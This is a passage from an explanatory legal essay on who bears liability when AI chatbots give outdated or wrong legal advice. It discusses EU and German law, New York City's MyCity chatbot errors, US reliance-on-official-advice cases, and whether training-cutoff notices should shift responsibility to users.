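The developer could still object that software is a product but information isn't, and that a chatbot's answer is information. In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that inaccurate and harmful advice about using a plant as a remedy did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. The worker could reply that a chatbot generates its advice, while a newspaper only prints it, so a bad answer is a software malfunction. That reply seems reasonable, but the directive doesn't settle the point.

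People in the EU who lose only money have to rely on national law. Under section 675 of the German Civil Code, someone who only gives advice isn't responsible for the results unless a contract, a tort or another statute makes them liable. A consumer with a contract for a legal app has more protection, because German consumer law requires sellers of digital products to supply the updates needed to keep those products in line with the contract. These updates arguably include new law if the seller promised current legal information.

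The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for such rules in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers are split over reviving them.

### When the chatbot is the government's

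New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to explain city rules to businesses. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, landlords they could reject tenants with housing vouchers, and shops they could refuse cash. All three were illegal. The answer about cash would have been right before a 2020 city law, but nobody seems to have established whether outdated text caused the error. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down.

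A shop owner who followed such advice would mainly want a defence against a fine. The classic case on this defence is *Raley v. Ohio* (1959). The chairman of a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. A state immunity law had removed that right, and Ohio prosecuted the witnesses for contempt when they refused to answer. The US Supreme Court held that the state couldn't convict people for doing what its officials had told them they could do.

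Courts keep this defence narrow. The defendant usually needs a clear statement from an official with authority over the matter, and must have relied on it reasonably and in good faith. A chatbot isn't an official, though a court could treat its answers as statements by the agency that publishes them. A notice telling users to check the answer makes reliance look less reasonable. The defence also comes from criminal law, so it may not apply if a fine for refusing cash is a civil matter.

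A claim based on outdated advice is even weaker when someone wants money from the government. In 1986 Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The staff described the old rule, which Congress had changed in 1982. He worked extra hours based on their answer and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against him because the government can't pay out money that Congress hasn't authorised, whatever its staff say. The result would presumably be the same if a chatbot had given the outdated answer.

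The legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky argue that automated guidance, such as the US tax authority's online assistant, often presents unclear law as simple and settled, and that people who follow it can't rely on the answers in a dispute as they could on more formal guidance. People who can afford a lawyer get advice that protects them better. Following Blank and Osofsky's research, the Administrative Conference of the United States, an advisory body, recommended in 2022 that agencies let users keep a dated record of the exchange and consider whether good-faith reliance should protect users from penalties. Agencies don't have to follow these recommendations. A dated record would especially help someone like Richmond, because it would show which version of the rule the agency had given him.

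### Should a cutoff notice shift responsibility?

Suppose the cyclist's chatbot had displayed "My training data ends in 2021, and laws may have changed." There is a fair case for putting the loss on her, because the notice was true, she knew what was at stake, and the current statute was free online. A developer can't follow every amendment in every country, and if it had to pay for each outdated answer, it might refuse legal questions altogether. That would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Florida's courts could also take her carelessness into account. Under the same 2023 statute that shortened her deadline, someone more than half to blame for their own loss generally recovers nothing in a negligence case.

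On the other side, a notice that appears with every answer doesn't help a user tell which answers are wrong. The cyclist had no particular reason to suspect this deadline had changed, and a confident answer of "four years" would have reassured her. The company can also check more easily than she can. Suppose one in 10,000 such questions leads someone to lose a claim worth $120,000 on average. The expected harm is then $12 a question, while an automatic search of the current statute costs perhaps a few cents. If a general notice shifted the whole loss to users, the company would lose much of its reason to pay for that search.

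The fairest rule probably depends on what the notice says and who reads it. If the cyclist ignored a notice that said "I can't confirm Florida's deadline after 2021, so check section 95.11 before relying on this", most of the blame would be hers, because it states the risk and what to do about it. A lawyer needs less warning because lawyers already have a duty to check. A notice should give the least protection to a government that wants to punish someone for following its own chatbot, since that government made the rule, published the answer and can waive the fine.
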